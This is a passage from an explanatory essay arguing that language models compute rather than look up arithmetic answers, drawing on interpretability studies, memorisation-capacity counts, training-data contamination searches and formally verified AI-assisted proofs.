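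In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers, and most of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds when the answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and together they give 158 the highest score.

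The researchers could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got some of the covered sums right, partly because several other rules supported the right answer.

They also investigated why the model gets some sums wrong. They had thought it might have too few rules for those sums, but the sums it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right. Those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer, and their combined effect was too weak to produce it. The model had rules that applied to these sums, so its errors don't look like missing entries in a lookup table.

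The two descriptions may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds when the total ends in 5 could be detecting one position on the ten-dial, and one that responds to totals between 150 and 180 could be detecting a stretch of the line. Claude's two paths also fit this picture, since one finds the last digit and the other finds the rough size.

The disagreement is about whether these neurons belong to a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark think they largely do. Nikankin and colleagues think that the rules are independent and that periodic features like the dials are only part of the explanation. The question matters because we would expect a single method to be about equally reliable for all short sums, while a collection of rules could fail on unexpected ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock could be one of several methods in the same model. They found weaker evidence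 for it in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at adding. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

Still, a model could easily have stored whole answers to sums this short, and neither team found that it had.

### What the 2026 experiments add

Most of this research covers sums that models get right. Wen and colleagues, whose results suggested that Qwen3-4B estimates its carries, also looked inside the model when it was making mistakes. They trained classifiers to read from its last layer the sum of the digits in the current column and the push towards a carry from the columns to the right. If the digit the model was about to write did not match these readings, they replaced it with the digit the readings implied. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent.

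They then tested which of the two readings was at fault. Combining the model's own column sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the true column sum and the model's own carry. Supplying the true carry corrected 69 per cent of the model's wrong digits, so the model usually had the right column sum even when it wrote the wrong digit. As with the patient who always subtracted the smaller digit, a single faulty step, here the carry, caused a large share of the mistakes.

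Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's internal state towards a larger carry, and its most likely output digit went up by one. States close to the borderline between two carries needed a smaller push. They illustrated this with only one group of column sums, so this result is less thoroughly tested than the rest.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, followed up on the bag of heuristics by testing whether a model uses the same neurons when the same arithmetic problem appears as symbols, computer code or a word problem. The models' scores depended heavily on the format. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 96.9 per cent of a set of multiplications written as code, 75.4 per cent written as symbols and 65.3 per cent written as word problems.

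The researchers found a compact set of neurons that the model used for all three formats. They then took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the values of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

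Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures came from the state of machinery that the formats share. They may be right, but the repairs could have a less interesting explanation. The neurons are in the later layers, where the model is already forming its answer, so the researchers may largely have been copying the right answer into the failed attempt. Even then, the attempt must have gone wrong earlier, for example in working out which numbers to combine. And since the model could do the same sum in another format, the failure did not show that it lacked the ability.

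### Why ordinary training failed to teach multiplication

All these models could already do most of the sums that researchers gave them. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a model that failed almost completely. They trained small two-layer networks to multiply two four-digit numbers. A network that saw only questions and answers got less than 1 per cent right. Another network of the same size got 100 per cent right. It first saw examples with the working written out, and the researchers removed a little more of the working in each round until only the question and answer were left.

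Multiplication is hard because each digit of the answer depends on many pairs of digits. To find the hundreds digit of 1234 × 5678, one adds three products, 2 × 8, 3 × 7 and 4 × 6, to get 61. Adding the 5 carried from the tens gives 66, so one writes 6 and carries 6. To find the thousands digit, one adds that carry to four more products.

Inside the successful network, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at various positions in the text. The second layer then fetched the products it needed for each digit of the answer. The network had computed these products while working on the problem rather than recalling an answer from training. Bai and colleagues could also read the running total quite accurately from this network, but not from the one that failed.

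The failed network learned to predict the first digit of the answer and the last three, but never the four in the middle, so it was not looking up whole products. Training works by small adjustments, and none of these could improve this partial solution.

Bai and colleagues then trained a network like the failed one to also predict the running total at each digit, without showing it any written working. It got 99 per cent right, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* When the researchers looked inside, they found that it too had learned to store and fetch partial products.

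The first network failed because it could not multiply, not because the question was badly worded. Two other networks of the same size did learn to multiply, and the difference was in how the networks learned, so it would have been wrong to infer from the first network's failure that networks of this kind can only retrieve answers.

Researchers disagree about why the network failed at multiplication. Bai and colleagues say that ordinary training struggles to connect pieces of information that are far apart in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes that distance to writing the problem on a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, every step involves only neighbours, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers is enough. On this view, the network that failed was somewhat like a person doing long multiplication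 without setting it out in columns. Much of the smaller network's success is due to the grid, though, which someone who knew how to multiply had to choose.

Size may also matter. A 12-layer version of the failed network did no better, but Bai and colleagues also cite a model with two billion adjustable numbers that reached 95 per cent after further training on multiplication. *LLM Mental Math*'s June 2026 update showed that these results don't mean today's leading models can't multiply.

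### Retrieval as part of a computation

The models studied here often both compute and retrieve to produce a single answer, although Premise 3 treats the two as alternatives. Claude retrieves the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, estimates the size of the total, and combines the two. It needs both to get 95. Qwen3-4B gets its column sums almost exactly right and estimates its carries. Claude's table of last digits is a real example of what Levesque's Book B illustrated, a small table used within a larger method.

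A memorised rule differs from an entry in a lookup table because it applies to more than one sum. The rule "if both numbers are odd, the total is even" covers a quarter of all sums, most of which the model has never seen. Nikankin and colleagues describe each neuron as a memorised heuristic, so a sceptic could still argue that a model using hundreds of these rules is only consulting its memory. But if applying rules learned earlier counts as retrieval, a child who adds in columns is only retrieving too, and the sceptic has not identified anything unusual about language models.

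These experiments don't show that language models compute everything they say. That conclusion would generalise from one task, which is the error in premise 4.

### Longer sums and written working

The findings about large models cover a narrow range of arithmetic. As Bie and colleagues point out, Nikankin and colleagues considered only answers that a model produces in a single forward pass, where each number is one token of up to three digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also chose numbers that fit into single tokens, as did Naganna and colleagues. The carry and alignment errors in long sums arise when a model must line up many tokens and write its answer piece by piece. A helix for numbers below 100 does not explain how a model does that. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a model which reads single digits needs an additional method even to combine two digits into one number.

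Wen and colleagues did study longer answers, but they did not trace where in the network the column sums and carries come from.

People also increasingly use models that write out their working or run code. Explaining one of those answers would mean following thousands of forward passes, each of which uses what the model has written so far. The models whose internals researchers have studied are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may do addition differently. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the Claude model was already Anthropic's lightweight one in 2024.

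Researchers also tend to find what they can recognise. Nikankin and colleagues chose their categories of rules by looking for patterns that made sense to them, and acknowledge that this may have biased the results. The 9 per cent of important neurons that fit no category could be doing something no one has thought of.

### Methods that people don't use

Someone might accept all of the evidence above and still say that the models are not *really* adding, because schools don't teach children to add by turning dials or combining hundreds of weak rules. Millière and Rathkopf call one version of this response "mechanistic chauvinism". It assumes that if a model reaches its answers in a substantially different way from people, its method can't be general, even if the model does as well as people or better.

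Millière and Rathkopf reply that a method should be judged by how general and flexible it is. A giant table of sums would fail this test because it could not deal with new cases, while a general method for addition would pass, however strange it looked. This seems right, and nobody applies a stricter rule to people. An adult who turns 9 + 6 into 10 + 5 is adding, and so is one who counts up from 9. The dials are not so strange either. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal digits work in a similar way, with the last digit repeating every ten numbers, the one before it every hundred, and so on.

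But a strange method may also be brittle. The bag of heuristics gets some short sums wrong in ways a user couldn't predict. Qwen3-4B's estimated carries fail near the borderline between carrying and not carrying, where someone working from right to left has no special difficulty. When Yan and colleagues replaced digits with letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy collapsed even though the prompt explained the column method. Preferring the school method therefore need not be human chauvinism, because anyone who has learned it can add numbers of any length, in any set of ten symbols.

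By that standard, even the small network's method is limited. It is almost perfectly accurate on the sums it was built for, but the network receives each number as a separate label with no digits. It has learned where to place 113 labels on its dials, and it could not correctly place a new one without more training.

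## Correct answers that could not have been stored

Looking inside a network takes a lot of work, and researchers have mostly done it for small models and short sums. Checking a model's answers takes less work and can also rule out a lookup table. If a system correctly answers questions drawn at random, and the possible questions far outnumber the answers it has room to store, then it can't be retrieving whole answers. Levesque used this argument about Book A, and Shieber used it about conversation. To apply it to a language model, we need to know roughly how much the model can store.

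### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can store by training models on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict one only by memorising it. Each string had 64 tokens chosen from a set of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The researchers measured how many fewer bits they needed to describe the strings when they used a trained model's predictions. As they added strings, the amount a model had memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the model).

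These models followed the design of GPT-2 and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of at least 50,000. The figure is also a lower bound, since better training might have stored more. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Other estimates go lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits, with the low end coming from models that memorised made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for another family of small models trained on random data. The argument holds under any of these estimates, because each extra digit multiplies the number of possible sums by a hundred.

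### Counting the sums

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters has room for 3.6 × 10¹² bits. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so two of them can form 8.1 × 10⁹ pairs, and recording each total takes about 17.5 bits. All the totals together need about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, or 4 per cent of the room available. The totals for six-digit numbers no longer fit:

| Digits in each number | Possible pairs | Bits needed for all the totals | Share of the totals that would fit |
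|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | All |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 21% |
| 7 | 8.1 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | About 1 in 770 million |
| 100 | 8.1 × 10¹⁹⁹ | 2.7 × 10²⁰² | About 1 in 10¹⁹⁰ |

These figures favour the lookup-table explanation because they assume that the model stores only sums, without even any English, and that finding the right entry takes up no space. A higher estimate of capacity would barely change the result. A parameter written in 32 bits can hold at most 32 bits of information, and at that limit a trillion-parameter model could store every six-digit sum but less than 2 per cent of the seven-digit ones. Treating 47 + 35 and 35 + 47 as a single entry would only halve the space needed.

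A designer could compress the table, as Book B does by replacing 10²⁰⁰ entries with a pamphlet. But a system that stores sums in this form has to rebuild each total from the digits when someone asks for it, which counts as computing under the working definition above.

### What one correct answer shows

If a table could hold a share *s* of the possible answers, and a model gets a share *a* of randomly chosen questions right, then apart from lucky guesses the model must have answered at least *a* − *s* of the questions correctly without the table. A trillion-parameter model that scored 50 per cent on six-digit sums could have got at most 21 of those 50 points from stored sums.

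In tests by Yan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B correctly added about 60 per cent of pairs of 18- to 20-digit numbers. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its seven billion parameters could store about 400 million such totals, but there are 8 × 10³⁵ pairs of 18-digit numbers alone. Stored sums can therefore explain almost none of its correct answers, even though it got about 40 per cent of the sums wrong.

This makes a success much more informative than a failure. One wrong answer to a 40-digit sum shifted even odds only to 1.8 to 1 in favour of stored sums over a procedure that slips on 2 per cent of digits. That procedure gets the sum right about 45 per cent of the time. A system with only stored sums would almost certainly have to guess, and its best guess would be right about once in 10⁴⁰ tries. So a single correct answer favours the procedure by more than 10³⁹ to 1. This holds only if the model answers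 without a calculator.

The counting argument also requires the numbers to be chosen at random, and Bie and colleagues picked each one uniformly from all the numbers of its length. People who make up a long sum tend to choose memorable numbers. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 to 12345678 + 87654321. When the researchers removed the final 1 from the second number, GPT-3 gave the same answer, though the correct total was now 21111110. They guessed that it had memorized the first sum from the internet. There are 8.1 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, but the pair in that sum was far from a random choice.

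The counting argument rules out only whole stored answers. The model could still be using a column procedure, dials, or a large collection of rules of thumb. The argument also doesn't apply to short sums, because a small table could hold them all. Researchers need other evidence to find out whether a model has stored those.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the test questions in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports such a check for GPT-3. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 got 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions and 94.2 per cent of three-digit subtractions right. The researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions in its training data. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which suggested that it was attempting the calculation. However, the researchers searched for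 only two ways of writing a sum, "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456", so they would have missed sums set out in columns or given in the opposite order.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) made a similar search for Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its training data. Dalton searched about 2.6 million records from the later stages of training for 98 sums each at two, four and six digits. The records contained 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and none of the six-digit sums. The finished model correctly answered nearly all the two-digit sums and 72.8 per cent of the six-digit sums for which it completed an answer.

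We can therefore learn little from the high score on two-digit sums, since the model had seen most of them. The six-digit score is better evidence, but Dalton did not search the much larger body of text from the first stage of training. This omission matters less because, at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of this size could store only about 0.15 per cent of all six-digit sums. Dalton gave half of the test sums a particular pattern of carries, so the sample was not fully random, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the score and the share the model could store.

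Exact searches work less well for word problems, because a slightly reworded copy can also give away the answer. The Google researchers whose search Grunewald cited therefore scored how much the test problems overlapped with each 500-character stretch of their model's mathematical training text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that they then read the 250 closest matches, many of them from homework-help sites, before concluding that the problems were not in the training text. Outsiders can rarely repeat such checks, since most developers do not publish their training data.

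### What real retrieval looks like

Language models do store some text word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it reproduced almost the entire book. A good sense of English can't explain this, because even a model that gave every correct next token a 90 per cent chance would produce a particular 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Yet most of the 14 models they tested had not memorised most of the 200 books in the study.

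A large language model cannot memorise most of its training text. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, could store about one bit for every 500 tokens. In their experiments on ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn reusable patterns.

How much stored text a model reproduces depends on the prompt. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the outputs of three models with their complete training data. The longest stretch that an output shared with the data averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, and 13 to 18 when it was an ordinary sentence. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as they did when given the opening of a document, but most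 of this was licences, code and templates that appear many times in the data.

Researchers can use the same behaviour to test whether a model has memorised a benchmark. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first part of problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

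When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained specially for mathematics, was given 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6 per cent. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, it completed none and correctly answered 2 per cent. Many of the MATH-500 problems were evidently in its training data, so its score on them is poor evidence that it can do mathematics. But reproducing a question doesn't show that the model also retrieved the answer. In the example about 2²⁴, it also wrote out a correct line of reasoning, which it could have memorised or worked out.

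A word-for-word match can also wrongly suggest memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a case in which models reproduced training text and comparable unseen text at about the same rate, because they were copying from the prompt. A test for memorisation therefore needs a comparison with new material, which LiveMathBench provided for Qwen.

### Problems written after training

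Researchers can avoid leaked questions by writing new ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues built a program that generates random calculations of any length, and used it only after Qwen2.5 was released. One five-step example starts with 45², ends with 81² and has a nested fraction in between. Qwen's accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps rose. We would expect this from a system that carries out the steps and sometimes makes mistakes, whereas a table of whole answers would do badly even on the shorter calculations.

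The new calculations also showed that an earlier result was misleading. Other researchers had found that Qwen's MATH-500 score improved after further training that rewarded its answers at random, even though such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. On the new calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Wu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve what it already remembered.

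New wording, like new numbers, can test whether a model is relying on stored answers. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs that four small models had seen GSM8K, a set of school word problems, during training. The signs disappeared when the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators and changed nothing else.

Newly written questions can still resemble old ones, so a model may answer them with a template. A problem that people have tried and failed to solve for decades is a more demanding test, because the model's training data can't have contained a solution.

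### Proofs that nobody had written

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. This limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it only as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, without an ordinary paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

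The Lean code for the proof runs to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, and two tools confirmed that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis and not some easier claim. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

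A lookup table can return a proof only if someone has put the proof in it. "The Riemann hypothesis is true" was easy to store or guess, since there were only two possible answers and many mathematicians believed this one. But the problem is so famous that mathematicians would almost certainly have noticed a correct proof if anyone had published one before November 2026. This reasoning is weaker for obscure problems, where a forgotten paper may well contain the answer.

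A sceptic could reply that the ideas came from Alpöge. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search, starting from a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about Alpöge and Claude together, and it would be difficult to say how much each contributed.

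Another result from Anthropic avoids this difficulty. An operator is a rule for transforming the points of a space. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof that the answer is no. An internal Claude model had constructed an operator with no such subspace, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

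Mathematicians already had counterexamples to the invariant subspace problem for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. A model that retrieved the nearest stored result could have offered one of those, which would not have answered the question about Hilbert spaces. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) checked for this mistake. The auditors rebuilt the proof from scratch, ran it through three checkers and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces.

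Computer checking matters because a long proof can look right but be wrong. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by one of its models in October 2026, it warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). A wrong proof would not be evidence that the model computed its answer, since text that merely resembles mathematics is easy to produce.

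### "It only recombines what it has read"

The usual reply is that such a proof contains nothing new, because the model only recombined mathematics it had stored. Some evidence supports this. In June 2026 a group of mathematicians announced the results of First Proof, a test of ten research problems. The best system solved six or seven. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the models were particularly good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques in new places. One model succeeded with a strategy that the mathematicians who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

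Even if every new proof by a model consists of old pieces, the pieces still have to go together in the right order. If a proof took only 100 steps, and each step used one of 1,000 known results, there would be 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences, almost none of which would prove anything. A blind search through them would never finish, and a table could not list them. So something must select pieces that suit the problem and fit them together.

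Someone who says that a model recombines stored pieces to suit a new problem is describing a procedure, and has given up the claim that the model looks up its answers. The user of Book B also combines stored sums by rule. Human mathematicians build on theorems they have read, and Alpöge's code relies on Mathlib, a large library of proofs that people had already checked. Trying many combinations and keeping those that pass a check would not be looking up answers either.

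The objection still has some force as a claim about depth. ELIZA also recombined stored pieces by rule, so doing that is not impressive by itself. A proof that applies a known technique is less original than one that introduces a new idea, and it is reasonable to ask which kind the models produce. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's code, they wrote of "the new ideas in this proof", but they also looked forward to work that would explain those ideas.

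Lean can't show whether a proof is original, because it checks only whether the proof is correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Mathocalypse* (2026) the day after OpenAI released its manuscripts. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a major conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and came with a Lean proof. Yet Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new results. Until people understand them, nobody can say with much confidence how original they are.

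### One model can do both

A proof shows that a model worked something out in that case, but the same model may still be reciting when it solves a textbook exercise that appeared hundreds of times in its training data. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 21.2 per cent of the problems word for word, which is good evidence of memorisation. But memorised sums can't explain how well a model of the same name did at long additions in tests by Yan and colleagues.
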